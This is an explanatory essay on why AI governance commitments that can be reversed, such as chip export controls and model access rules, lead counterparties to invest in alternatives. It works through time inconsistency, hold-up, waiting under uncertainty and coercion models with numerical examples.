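# Why unstable AI governance commitments push counterparties toward independence

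## The claim and the ideas behind it

Much of AI governance consists of one party telling others how it will behave. The United States government announces which countries may buy advanced AI chips. AI companies announce who may use their models and what tests they will run before releasing a new one. Researchers and officials have discussed agreements in which states would refrain from certain kinds of development. Others plan and spend money based on these announcements, which the party that made them can often reverse within days.

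In June 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after the government lifted the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A firm abroad that had built a product on Fable 5 got the model back in under three weeks, but its managers now knew that a letter from the US government could shut the product down.

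The general claim about AI governance is that when one party makes a commitment it can reverse, the other expects a reversal and invests in an alternative. The second party then has less to fear from being cut off, so the first can ask less of it than before. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity*, a University of Surrey study of export controls on AI: "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argued in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, an opinion piece published the day Fable 5 came back, that Washington had already taught foreign governments and businesses that relying on American AI is a risk in itself.

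Any step in this chain can fail. A customer may not be troubled by one interruption. A government may fully expect another but be unable to afford a substitute; Woodward and Rogoyski themselves conclude that building a national AI capability is only partly feasible for all but a handful of states. And a country that does build one might have done so anyway, in which case the broken commitment was not the cause.

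### The terms

A commitment is a statement by one party about its own future conduct that another party plans around. It doesn't have to be legally binding, so a company's blog post counts if a regulator relies on it. The committing party is the government, company or state that makes the statement and could later change it. If it provides chips or models, it is also the supplier. The counterparty is whoever relies on the commitment or is the target of the rule, such as an allied ministry that rents an American model or a Chinese chip buyer that American rules aim to keep out.

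The counterparty's outside option is what it would still have if the relationship ended tomorrow. A hospital network that runs its scheduling on a foreign company's model would still have its staff, and perhaps an older and weaker system. The worse that fallback, the more the supplier can demand. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) formalizes this with a model of a dominant country that wants foreign firms and governments, over which it has no legal authority, to accept burdens such as paying higher prices, dropping a rival's technology or making a political concession. The targets comply voluntarily, and they stop once the demands would leave them worse off than losing the relationship. Leverage here means the most the committing party can demand before the counterparty prefers to walk away, which is the value of the relationship minus the outside option.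 A supplier can raise its leverage by offering something better or by keeping the alternatives poor.

Independence here means investment that improves a counterparty's outside option. It ranges from a contract with a second supplier, to an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run on their own machines), to a full domestic industry. At any of these levels, the counterparty may keep buying from the same supplier for years, but having an alternative ready still reduces that supplier's leverage. Sales figures alone are therefore a poor guide to whether the claim is true.

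### Why a sincere commitment may not be believable

Others can have reason to expect a party to reverse a commitment even if it made the commitment sincerely. The standard explanation comes from macroeconomics, and *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain.

Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build on a certain flood plain, but would think dams and levees worth their cost if houses stood there. It announces that it will build no defences. If people believed the announcement, they would live elsewhere. But they can work out that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the army's engineers later put up the levees.

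Before anyone builds on the floodplain, this government can keep people away by refusing to protect houses there. Once people have built, refusing only leaves them exposed to flooding. Its policy can now affect less, although its preferences are the same and it has learned nothing new. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning the plan that is best to announce today is no longer best to carry out when the day comes.

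Kydland and Prescott show the same thing with two periods and a little calculus. Write π₁ and π₂ for the government's policies in the two periods, x₁ and x₂ for what people decide to do, and S for the objective the government is trying to maximise. People look ahead, so their first decision depends on the policy they expect later: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). Their second depends on everything before it: x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). When period two arrives, x₁ is history, and the government picks the π₂ that satisfies

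∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could bind itself in period one would include one more term:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0.

The addition measures how far the expected later policy shifts people's earlier decisions, multiplied by how much the government cares about that shift. A government choosing afresh in period two leaves it out, since those earlier decisions are by then beyond its reach. (Their vocabulary can mislead. They call the policy that a government would actually carry out at each step the "consistent" one, and it is the worse of the two.)

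In AI governance, π₂ might be next year's export rule and x₁ what a foreign government builds this year. The extra term drops out only if the foreign government would build the same things whatever rule it expected, or if the country that sets the rule does not mind what gets built. Otherwise, the rule-setter has a reason to make promises now that it will have less reason to keep later. The derivation does not assume that the two sides want the same things, so it applies to rivals as well as to a government and its own citizens.

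Kydland and Prescott stress that the result is "not due to myopia" and that people need only some idea of how policy will respond to circumstances, not perfect foresight. The model's main limit is its short horizon. A government responsible for fifty flood plains might let the first one flood so that people believe what it says about the other forty-nine. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper for their Nobel prize in economics, acknowledges in a footnote that other outcomes are possible when the game has no final period. It is harder to judge how much a reputation can do in AI policy, where the people who would have to guard it may leave office in a few years.

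In the flood-plain story, a law against building on the plain would have solved the problem, because nobody would have had to guess what the government would do about the houses. Such a law is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes breaking a commitment slow, impossible or subject to a penalty, and AI policy has few of them.

### Strict rules, volatile rules and time-inconsistent rules

People who call a technology rule "unreliable" may mean any of three things, and the claim about independence depends on which one they mean.

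Strictness is how much a rule withholds on average, and a strict rule can be stable. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) describes American controls on sales to the Soviet Union and China during much of the Cold War as broad and stable, with private companies almost powerless to roll them back. Their strictness gave Soviet planners a strong reason to build at home, even though the controls were not volatile.

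Volatility is frequent or unannounced change, whatever the cause. In January 2026 the US government reopened a route for the chip designer Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China while interest was growing in Congress in restricting remote access to advanced computing. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the two developments sent "mixed signals" about what the United States was trying to accomplish. A rule can be both volatile and lenient. It can also change often without being volatile, if people know in advance how it will change. *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer from the St. Louis Fed, a regional US central bank, makes this point about economic policy, noting that a rule may prescribe different responses to different circumstances and still bind the policymaker. An export threshold that rose every year by a published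 formula would be flexible in this sense, and a chip buyer could plan around it.

Time inconsistency differs from both. The flood-plain government reverses itself once, in a direction everyone foresaw, so its policy is hardly volatile. A rule that changes because an election brought in people with other aims is not time-inconsistent, since no one has gone back on a plan that they themselves thought best. Kydland and Prescott treat a change of administration separately, as a change in the objective, and observe that it alters people's expectations immediately, before the new officials have done anything.

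In practice the categories overlap. Bloomfield and Gordon argue that American chip policy swings between strict and lax because the controls cost the companies the country relies on for its lead billions of dollars in sales, and a government can tolerate only so much of that pressure. If they are right, the volatility is partly repeated time inconsistency, because tight controls look best when they are announced and less attractive once the lost revenue shows up. This is an interpretation of motives, though a plausible one. If it is correct, replacing the officials would not end the swings.

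Keeping the three apart matters most when weighing evidence. If a country that has faced harsh and erratic rules invests heavily in its own chip industry, the investment alone cannot show whether the harshness or the unpredictability prompted it.

### Promises of access and promises of denial

At least at first, doubt about a commitment to keep supplying pushes a counterparty toward independence, while doubt about a commitment to keep withholding weakens that push.

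A customer who trusts its supplier to maintain access has little reason to pay for a substitute, but it has more reason once it loses that trust. Kydland and Prescott's other short example, patents, has the same structure. A government promises inventors protection so that they will invent. Once the invention exists, the efficient course is to let everyone copy it, and inventors who expect this would invest less. Similarly, a foreign firm that suspects its supplier will cut it off builds less on the supplier's product and sees more value in spending on a substitute.

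A commitment to deny something drives independence when people believe it. A country convinced that it will never again be able to buy advanced chips has the strongest possible motive to make them. If it suspects that the embargo will soften, it has a reason to wait, since an expensive new domestic industry might face superior imports the year it opens. The government in the flood-plain example said it would withhold protection, but people did not believe it and went on depending on that protection. On a strict reading, then, disbelief produced more dependence in the most famous example of an unbelievable commitment.

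That complicates the claim without refuting it, because a supplier that relents is in effect making a new promise of access, which the target may well doubt too. A sensible buyer would stock up while sales are allowed and plan for them to stop again. Bloomfield and Gordon say that China lawfully stockpiled equipment during the lax periods of American policy. A wavering embargo could therefore speed up independence or slow it down, depending on whether the target gives more weight to the chance that sales will resume or to the chance that they will stop again, and theory does not settle which.

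A single rule can promise access to some countries and restriction to others. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, gave eighteen close allies preferential access to advanced chips and models, almost entirely cut off countries under an arms embargo, and capped the computing power that everyone else could import. The Trump administration rescinded the framework that May, before its main obligations took effect, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. An ally and an embargoed country would have drawn quite different lessons from that reversal.

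A threat combines the two promises. A state that uses supply to extract a concession promises to withhold it if the other side refuses and to keep supplying if the other side agrees. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, argues that the target has to believe both promises for the threat to work. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, adds that even severe and credible threats can fail when the target does not believe that giving in will spare it. A target that expects to lose access whatever it does gains nothing by complying, so its money is better spent on an alternative.

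### Four kinds of AI commitment

Chip rules are export controls, which require a government licence before a good, technology or service reaches foreign persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department writes and revises them under a 2018 statute, which Congress could amend. The company that runs a model controls access to it, and since June 2026 a government can also control access by sending that company a letter. Company safety policies set out the tests and precautions a developer will apply to its own models, and the developer alone can change them. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Anthropic revised its policy without consulting affected parties, safety researchers or government bodies. An international agreement lasts as long as each member chooses to honour it, so the game-theoretic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) lets states restart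 development.

The terms "access" and "denial" apply directly to chips and models. They apply less well to safety policies and international agreements, because there a party promises to restrain its own conduct, and the counterparty has no supply to replace. A regulator that stops trusting a company's policy can write binding rules or build the expertise to test models itself. A state that doubts its treaty partner can keep a research programme ready to restart. These are outside options too, and they cost money, but they don't replace a supply as a country's own chip factory does.

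## When a counterparty decides to build its own alternative

An outside option costs money to maintain, so a counterparty that doubts a commitment has to decide whether its doubt justifies the expense. Suppose, using invented numbers, that access to foreign AI chips and models is worth 100 a year to a country that relies on them. If the supplier cuts off access, the country gets only 20 that year from older equipment and manual work, or 70 if it has a substitute. Keeping the substitute ready costs 15 a year, whether or not the supplier cuts off access.

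Let p be the chance that supply stops in any given year. Without a substitute, the country can expect 100(1 − p) + 20p = 100 − 80p. With one, it can expect 100(1 − p) + 70p − 15 = 85 − 30p. Building the substitute therefore adds 50p − 15, so it is worthwhile when p is above 0.3.

If the supplier is perfectly reliable (p = 0), building loses the country 15 a year. Building gains it 10 a year at even odds of denial and 35 if denial is certain, so steady denial gives the strongest incentive to build. An on-and-off rule strengthens the incentive only compared with reliable access. For an ally used to dependable supply, the rule raises the annual gain from building from −15 to 10, but for a country that was under a full embargo, it lowers the gain from 35 to 10.

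A substitute is worth keeping ready when p, the yearly chance of a cut-off, exceeds its yearly cost divided by what it saves in a cut-off year. This threshold varies widely between substitutes. An open-weight model on a ministry's own machines might save only 40 but cost 4, so it is worth having once p passes 0.1. A domestic chip industry that saved 50 and cost 45 would need p above 0.9, and one that cost more than 50 would be a mistake even under a permanent embargo. Chips are probably toward the expensive end. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes their supply chain as highly inelastic, with a small number of companies dominating steps such as design and fabrication. It nonetheless lists decoupling among the things that could undermine controls on computing power.

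Countries also differ in how much they would lose if a trading relationship ended. In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) simulated a break in trade between each of 3,160 pairs of countries, holding prices fixed to capture the immediate shock. In the median pair, one country's loss, as a share of its own economy, was more than four times the other's. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about one percent or less in either case. Small economies thus have more to gain from a fallback, but fewer users to share its cost.

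### Where the country gains and no firm will build

The analysis so far treats the country as a single decision-maker. In a market economy, a firm would have to build the substitute, and it would decide based on its own revenue. Suppose customers prefer the foreign product whenever they can get it, so the domestic maker sells only in years when supply is cut off and earns 25 in each. Its product is worth 50 to the country in those years, but customers bargain, and the government may well cap prices in an emergency. Since the maker pays the cost of 15 every year, it breaks even only when the yearly probability of a cutoff, p, reaches 0.6 (25p = 15).

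| Chance of a cut-off | Country without substitute | Country with substitute | Country's gain from building | Maker's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 85 | −15 | −15 |
| 0.3 | 76 | 76 | 0 | −7.5 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 70 | 10 | −2.5 |
| 0.6 | 52 | 67 | 15 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 55 | 35 | 10 |

When the probability of a supply cutoff is between 0.3 and 0.6, the country would gain from a substitute that no firm will provide. At 0.5, the maker expects to lose 2.5 a year on a project that would bring the country 10. The state therefore has to guarantee demand, either by paying the maker a retainer of 2.5 a year or by promising purchases that earn the maker 5 in each year that supply stays open.

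At p = 0.35, the country as a whole comes out 2.5 a year ahead, even though the maker needs a retainer of 6.25. The retainer only moves money from taxpayers to the maker, while users gain 8.75 a year on average because they have the substitute when they need it.

A government can also create customers for a substitute by restricting the foreign product, as Beijing has done by limiting purchases of Nvidia chips. In the example, this makes users lose 30 for every year they spend on the substitute while the better product is on offer.

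Whichever method the state chooses, the maker depends on a promise from its own government, and that promise has the same weakness as the flood-plain announcement. Once foreign supply returns, the ministry will be tempted to stop paying for an inferior product. A maker that expects this will want a long contract that domestic courts can enforce, and without one it may not build even if the subsidy looks generous.

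Under steady denial the difficulty disappears, because the maker earns 10 a year without help. Volatile rules therefore push private firms toward independence much less than an embargo does. If firms do become independent under volatile rules, a government has probably paid for part of it.

### What instability adds at the same odds

Two rules can withhold supply in the same number of years but give a buyer different reasons to act if only one of them provides advance notice. Suppose a substitute takes three years to build. If the supplier always announced a closure three years ahead, the buyer could wait for the announcement before building and still have the substitute running when supply stopped. It would never pay for a substitute unless a closure was coming.

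If a closure comes without warning, a country that starts building a substitute that day gets 20 a year instead of 70 for three years. The loss of 150 equals ten years of standby payments. If the closure lasts less than three years, starting late is useless because supply returns before the substitute is ready. A country can protect itself against unannounced closures only by keeping a substitute ready at all times.

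A buyer also has to estimate p, the chance of a cut-off in a given year, and each reversal should raise its estimate. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 1/10 and gives that estimate the weight of ten years of observation. One cut-off year raises the estimate to 2/11, or 0.18. A second in a row raises it to 3/12, or 0.25, and a third to 4/13, or about 0.31. That is just over the threshold for building, so a buyer who was right not to build before now has reason to.

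The estimate falls slowly once supply is restored. One normal year takes it to 4/14, or 0.29, which is just low enough for a country that has not started building to shelve the plan. Suppose, though, that a country has already built its substitute, and that 10 of the 15 it spends each year repays the construction debt, which it owes either way, while 5 is upkeep. It will then keep the substitute as long as 50p exceeds 5, or p is above 0.1. With four cut-offs on record, the estimate takes twenty-seven uninterrupted years to fall back to 0.1, although three bad years were enough to make the country build.

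How quickly the buyer's estimate changes depends on how much experience it is based on. If the original 0.1 had come from a hundred years with ten cut-offs, three more in a row would raise it only to 13/103, or about 0.13, and nobody would build. A few lapses therefore do less damage to an ally with a long record of dependable dealing than to a new supplier. The calculation also assumes that the same process produces each year's decision. After a change of government or a new statute, a buyer might reasonably discard the old record and start again with a less certain estimate, which a single cut-off would change a lot.

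### Hold-up

The supplier in the example either delivers or does not, but a supplier can also keep delivering and use the possibility of a cut-off to ask for more, which economists call hold-up. Building on Oliver Williamson's work on opportunism in contracts, Klein, Crawford and Alchian explain hold-up with a printing press in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). The press owner agrees to serve a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 in fixed costs and $1,500 in running costs. The only other publisher who could use the press where it stands would pay at most $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the first publisher can plead hard times and offer barely more than $3,500, and the owner will do better to accept than to leave. The owner then loses nearly $2,000 a day of the expected income to the publisher.

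The press owner can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper with no other press loses heavily if it cannot print, so the owner can allege breakdowns or unusual maintenance costs and demand a higher price. Klein and colleagues point out that a publisher who sees this coming may pay for standby facilities "otherwise not worthwhile" and will make fewer specialised investments, to avoid being "locked in". Even a publisher indifferent to risk would spend money to be in a better position when the demand arrives. In a footnote, Klein and colleagues call the relevance to private investment in politically unstable countries "painfully obvious".

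Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) see two ways to protect a specialised investment from a trading partner who might later exploit it, contract and ownership. Courts can enforce a contract, or the fear of losing future business can, but they expect the cost of contracting to rise faster than the cost of ownership as the investment becomes more specialised. Even a clear contract gives limited protection if the damage would come from a production delay during the lawsuit. Newspaper publishers generally owned their presses and book publishers generally did not, which they suggest is partly because books are less urgent to print. By the same reasoning, a ministry that runs border checks on a rented AI model has more reason to own a fallback than one that uses it to draft reports. A foreign customer is also in a weaker position than the publisher, since it has little chance of getting a court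 to order another government to license an export.

Hold-up lowers the probability of a cutoff at which building a substitute is worthwhile. Suppose a substitute lets the country refuse concessions worth 10 that the supplier would otherwise collect in each year that supply continues. Building is then worthwhile when 50p + 10(1 − p) exceeds 15, or when p is above 0.125. A country may therefore rationally build a substitute even if it thinks the supplier will probably never cut it off.

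### Why a country can end up more dependent than it would choose

A firm that expects hold-up can decline the deal, but *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade* (McLaren, 1997) showed that a small country may not have that option. The idea came from Canada's 1988 debate over a free-trade agreement with the United States, which either side could cancel on six months' notice. Marjorie Bowker, a retired judge who campaigned against the agreement, argued that Canadian industry would retool for the American market and that the US government could then threaten to cancel whenever it wanted something.

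In McLaren's model, workers in a small country and a large one must choose an industry before their governments set tariffs. If workers in the small country expect a negotiated agreement, they all go into the export industry. Failed talks would then badly hurt their country, so the large country can demand large concessions in return for an agreement. If they expect a trade war, some of them stay in the industry that competes with imports, and the large country has less to gain from a punishing tariff. When the two economies are similar, or when imports are a poor substitute for exports, the small country ends up worse off if its workers expect negotiations than if they expect a trade war or if it doesn't trade at all.

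An earlier version, McLaren (1994), gives more of the calculations. In a case with a middling degree of substitution, the small country's comparative advantage in its export good has to exceed sixteen to one before the country should prefer negotiation. A threshold that high is a reason for caution about the model, which assumes that workers choose once and can never retrain, and that there is only one country to trade with. McLaren also says that the argument is not meant to condemn bilateral trade agreements.

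These doubts apply more to the size of the effect than to the mechanism. Each worker who moves into the export industry slightly weakens the country's bargaining position, and none of them takes that into account. A firm considering a printing press makes the whole decision itself, so it can do no worse than if it had never met its customer, whereas thousands of people in a country decide separately and can collectively end up worse off than if the large partner did not exist. Similarly, a hospital that moves its scheduling onto a foreign AI model considers its own savings but not the effect on the country's ability to manage without the foreign supplier.

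This gives the state a second reason to act, besides the maker's shortfall in revenue. In McLaren's model, a modest subsidy to the industry that competes with imports improves the small country's terms if a trade war is coming. If workers expect an agreement, only a large subsidy works, because the export industry still attracts every worker when the subsidy is small. McLaren also speculates that trade with several partners would help, and cites the historian Macaulay's view that the best thing after independence is "a very wide dependence, a dependence on the whole world". For a buyer of AI, that would mean adding a second and third foreign supplier, which is usually cheaper than building a national industry.

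### When it pays to wait

Hold-up theory predicts that a buyer in doubt will hedge, while the theory of irreversible investment predicts that it will delay. The standard reference for the second theory is Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that invests today and cannot get its money back gives up the chance to invest later with better information, and that chance is worth more when the future is harder to predict. The 1996 paper *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* found, in a panel of American manufacturers, that firms invested less when uncertainty was higher. Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-see*, modelled a firm that does not know how a one-time change in tax policy will turn out. The firm stops investing until the policy is settled, then carries out the projects it had delayed.

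The running example shows when each prediction holds. Suppose the substitute costs 100 to build, which the country repays at 10 a year for ten years, ignoring interest. On a known date, the supplier will decide, at even odds, either to supply reliably for good or to stop for good. If the country builds before the decision and supply turns out to be safe, it has wasted 100. If it waits and supply stops, it goes without a substitute for longer than it had to, at a cost of 35 a year. Since the two outcomes are equally likely, waiting is better if the extra delay is less than 100/35 years, or just under three.

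Waiting for the decision before starting to build adds a delay equal to the time until the decision or the time it takes to build, whichever is shorter. A country should therefore wait if the decision will come within a year, even if building takes five, or if it could arrange a substitute within months of an unfavorable decision. Starting early is better only when the decision is years away and building is slow. Waiting is harder when officials revise the rules every few months, because the matter is never settled.

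Being able to stop halfway also favours an early start. If the country could abandon the project on good news and lose only 40, it should tolerate a delay of little more than a year. Formal work on construction time fits this pattern. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that uncertainty discourages investment when building is quick. When building is slow enough, rising uncertainty encourages investment up to a point and then discourages it, and that point is higher when construction takes longer. In the model of *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, uncertainty does not affect the timing or size of the investment once the lag passes a certain length, provided the investor does not discount the future.

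Competition among makers can also shorten the wait. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, studied projects in which being first brings an advantage and each investor's return depends on whether others invest. The fear of being beaten reduces the value of waiting, sometimes to nothing, and combined with the dependence between investors' returns, it can bring investment forward. Two domestic chipmakers might invest sooner for this reason if both expect that only one will win the state's guarantee.

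Investors gain from waiting when they cannot recover the money they spend, so they should have little reason to delay cheap, reversible hedges such as testing an open-weight model or signing a small contract with a second cloud provider. A government that doubts its supplier would probably take these steps early, and build factories late or only with public money.

### What happened when a threat went away

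The best measurement of how doubt about a commitment changes investment comes from trade policy. The United States had charged China its ordinary, low tariffs since 1980, but only on a temporary basis. Congress voted every year in the 1990s on whether to revoke them, and the House of Representatives passed the bill three times, but it never became law. If it had, the average American tariff on Chinese goods in 2000 would have risen from 4 percent to 31 percent. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, and a few weeks later the United States made the low tariffs permanent. This ended the annual threat but barely changed the tariffs that Chinese exporters actually paid.

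Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, compared 3,211 product lines that China sold to the United States in both 2000 and 2005, some of which had faced a much worse threat than others. After controlling for changes in tariffs and transport costs, they found that exports grew faster where the threatened tariff had been higher. The difference began in 2002 and appeared only in industries where exporting requires an upfront cost that a firm cannot recover, as the theory of waiting predicts.

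China's boom had many causes, so the researchers tested other explanations. The products that had faced the largest American threat did not grow unusually fast in China's exports to the European Union and Japan, as they would have if China had simply become better at making them. American imports of the same products from other countries did not jump either. Taiwan, which joined the WTO at almost the same time but had never faced the annual vote, showed no effect.

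To estimate the size of the effect, they fitted a model of firms deciding whether to export. They inferred from Chinese exporters' behaviour that the firms saw about a 13 percent chance each year of losing the low tariffs. They concede that nobody can verify a belief about an event that never occurred. On this estimate, the end of the threat raised Chinese exports to the United States by 32 log points, or about 38 percent. China's share of American spending on manufactured goods, after adjustment, rose by 73 log points over the period, so the end of the threat accounts for more than a third of that rise. Entry and investment by Chinese exporters rose by an estimated 61 log points, or about 84 percent.

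Most of the effect came from the uncertainty itself. Ending the threat both fixed the tariff and set it below the average that firms had expected. To separate these two changes, Handley and Limão calculated what would have happened if the United States had locked tariffs in at the expected average. Exports would still have risen by 23 log points, or 71 percent of the total effect. This split depends on their model, but it is the clearest evidence that volatility matters apart from strictness, and that a threat nobody carries out can still greatly reduce investment.

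However, the study measured investment in the relationship. In the running example, a buyer who put the chance of a cut-off at 13 percent would not build the substitute, though it might well hesitate to tie itself more closely to the supplier. The result supports the claim that doubt makes counterparties hold back, but it doesn't show whether they spend the money on an alternative. The comparison with Europe hints that these exporters did not. If they had been cultivating European customers as insurance against the US threat, one might expect them to have eased off once the threat ended, especially in the products most exposed to it. The comparison shows no such change, although it was meant to check the method and is a weak test of hedging.

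Uncertainty can also increase trade for a while. VoxChina's *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* presents research showing that, in the same years before China's accession, buyers stocked up on storable goods ahead of a possible rise in barriers. A stockpile is a cheap, temporary substitute, and the extra orders look like good business to the supplier. Chips can be stockpiled too, so a surge in orders may mean that a customer is preparing to do without the seller. Access to a model that runs on the supplier's own computers can't be stored, so a customer who fears losing it has to find another model or go without.

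## What independence does to leverage, and why restraint is hard to promise

A supplier's leverage depends on whether its customer has a substitute. In the running example, a country that loses access to foreign chips and models drops from 100 a year to 20 if it has no substitute, so the supplier can demand up to 80. With a substitute, the country drops only to 70, so the supplier can demand at most 30. The substitute costs 15 a year, but this does not change the limit because the country pays it whether it stays with the supplier or leaves.

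Suppose the country expects the supplier to demand as much as it can. Without a substitute, the country would keep 100 − 80 = 20. With one, it would keep 100 − 30 − 15 = 55. The country therefore builds the substitute, and the supplier collects 30 a year instead of 80.

The supplier does better if it can limit its demands. If it promises never to demand more than 40, and the country believes the promise, the country keeps 60 by staying dependent. That is more than the 55 it would keep by building a substitute, so it does not build, and the supplier collects 40. Both sides gain because the country does not spend 15 a year on a substitute that would stand idle. The supplier gets 10 of the saving and the country gets 5. Any cap between 30 and 45 would divide the same saving differently.

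The value of restraint therefore depends on what the substitute would have cost. The open-weight model in the earlier example cost 4 a year and raised the country's fallback from 20 to 60. A country that adopts it pays the supplier up to 40 and keeps 56, so a cap could earn the supplier at most 4 more. A domestic chip industry costs 45 a year, so avoiding it leaves much more to share. A country that expected a demand of 80 would still build the industry, since building leaves it 25 and paying leaves it 20, but a cap below 75 would persuade it not to. If the industry cost more than 50, the country would pay the 80, and the supplier would have no reason to promise anything.

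These sums apply to a supplier that wants something from its customers. A government that withholds chips to keep them from a rival's army is not trying to collect 40 or 80. When the rival becomes independent, the government loses its ability to keep chips from that army.

### Why the cap is hard to believe

Once the country has decided not to build, the supplier can demand 80 instead of 40. The country is left with 20 whether it pays or refuses. The supplier's promise of restraint is therefore time-inconsistent, like a government's promise not to protect houses on a flood plain, which it has reason to break once the houses are built.

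A supplier that expects to deal with the country for many years has a reason to hold back. Suppose that after one breach the country builds its substitute and never trusts the supplier again, so the supplier collects 80 in the year of the breach and 30 in every later year. Let δ be the yearly discount factor, meaning the weight the supplier gives to a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. Keeping the promise is worth 40/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 80 + 30δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it pays only if

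40 ≥ 80(1 − δ) + 30δ, which means δ ≥ 0.8.

An interest rate of 5 percent implies a discount factor of about 0.95, so a patient state would keep its promise. The people who run the state may be less patient. An official who has a one-in-four chance of leaving office each year, and does not care what happens afterwards, has an effective discount factor of about 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71 and would break the promise.

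The calculation also assumes that the country can respond within a year. If a substitute takes three years to build, the supplier collects 80 three times before its income drops, and the threshold rises to about 0.93. Ignoring interest, the supplier gains 120 in those three years and then loses 10 a year, so the breach becomes a net loss only after fifteen years, when few of the officials responsible will still be in their posts.

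The promise is more credible when other customers can see how the supplier treats each of them. Suppose the supplier has ten identical customers, and all ten would build if it broke its word to one. Squeezing one customer earns an extra 40 once and then costs 100 a year, so even a supplier with a discount factor of 0.3 would refrain. But a supplier that expects to lose everyone's trust does better to squeeze all ten in the same year, and the discount factor needed for restraint is then 0.8 again. Reputation therefore restrains a supplier best when disputes come up one at a time. It also depends on customers believing that what happened to another country could happen to them, which an ally may doubt when the target was an adversary.

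Even if today's government keeps its word, the country has to consider whether later ones will. If q is the yearly chance that a government breaks the promise, a dependent country expects 60(1 − q) + 20q = 60 − 40q, against a certain 55 if it builds. It builds when q is above one in eight. An election every four years, with an even chance of bringing in a government that drops the cap, produces a reversal every eight years on average, which is at the threshold. If a breach lasted longer than a year, the country would build at a lower risk.

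A supplier could offer a lower cap to make up for the doubt. The table shows what different caps would require.

| Cap on the supplier's demand | What the country keeps if the cap holds | Discount factor the supplier needs to keep the promise | Highest yearly chance of breach the country will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 56 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 35 | 65 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 31 | 69 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

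A lower cap makes the country more willing to accept the risk of a breach, but it also makes a breach more profitable, so the supplier needs more patience to keep the promise. A supplier with a poor record therefore has to offer a low cap, which is the promise it is least likely to keep. If the country puts the chance of a breach above 0.3, no cap will work, because the supplier would have to accept less than the 30 it could collect from a country that had already built.

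### Dependence, and a general result about coercion

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the classic study of how trade creates this kind of power, examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade between the wars to gain influence over its neighbours. As Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), an essay in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Hirschman argued that trade can give one country power over another even when both enter it willingly and benefit, because one may need the trade much more. He advised small countries not to conduct too large a share of their trade with any one great power, and devised an index of concentration that economists now apply mostly to firms.

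Bhattathiripad and Veetil point out that Hirschman defined dependence by how well a country could replace a lost partner, but measured it by existing trade, as did most later researchers. The two can differ widely. A ministry may spend little on a foreign AI model that it would struggle to replace, and a lot on laptops that it could easily buy elsewhere.

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model what countries do when they expect a dominant power, or hegemon, to exploit their dependence. Their main example is American financial services, such as payment systems. In the model, the hegemon's service improves as more firms around the world use it, and each country has a home alternative that improves as more of its own firms use it.

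The model has three stages. At the beginning, every government sets taxes, subsidies and limits on its own firms. In the middle, the hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer: pay us and change which services you use, or lose access to ours. At the end, firms produce and consumers buy. A firm accepts the offer only if

V(accept) − T ≥ V(refuse),

where V(accept) is its profit with access to everything, T is the payment and V(refuse) is its profit with the home alternative alone. Clayton and colleagues call this the participation constraint. The hegemon raises T until the two sides are equal, so the firm ends up with exactly what it would have had if it refused. The country in the running example likewise ends up with 20 when it has no substitute.

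A government that foresees this gains nothing from the hegemon's better service, because the hegemon will take the whole benefit. It can help its firms only by improving their fallback, which gets better as more of them use the home service. In Proposition 4 of the paper, the country's best policy is therefore to subsidise the home service and ban the hegemon's completely. When every country does this, the hegemon has no power left, and all countries, including the hegemon, are worse off than if no country could coerce the others. Each country that leaves also makes the shared system less useful to those that remain, which can lead more of them to leave. In their essay, Clayton and colleagues suggest that the same economies of scale operate in information technology and AI.

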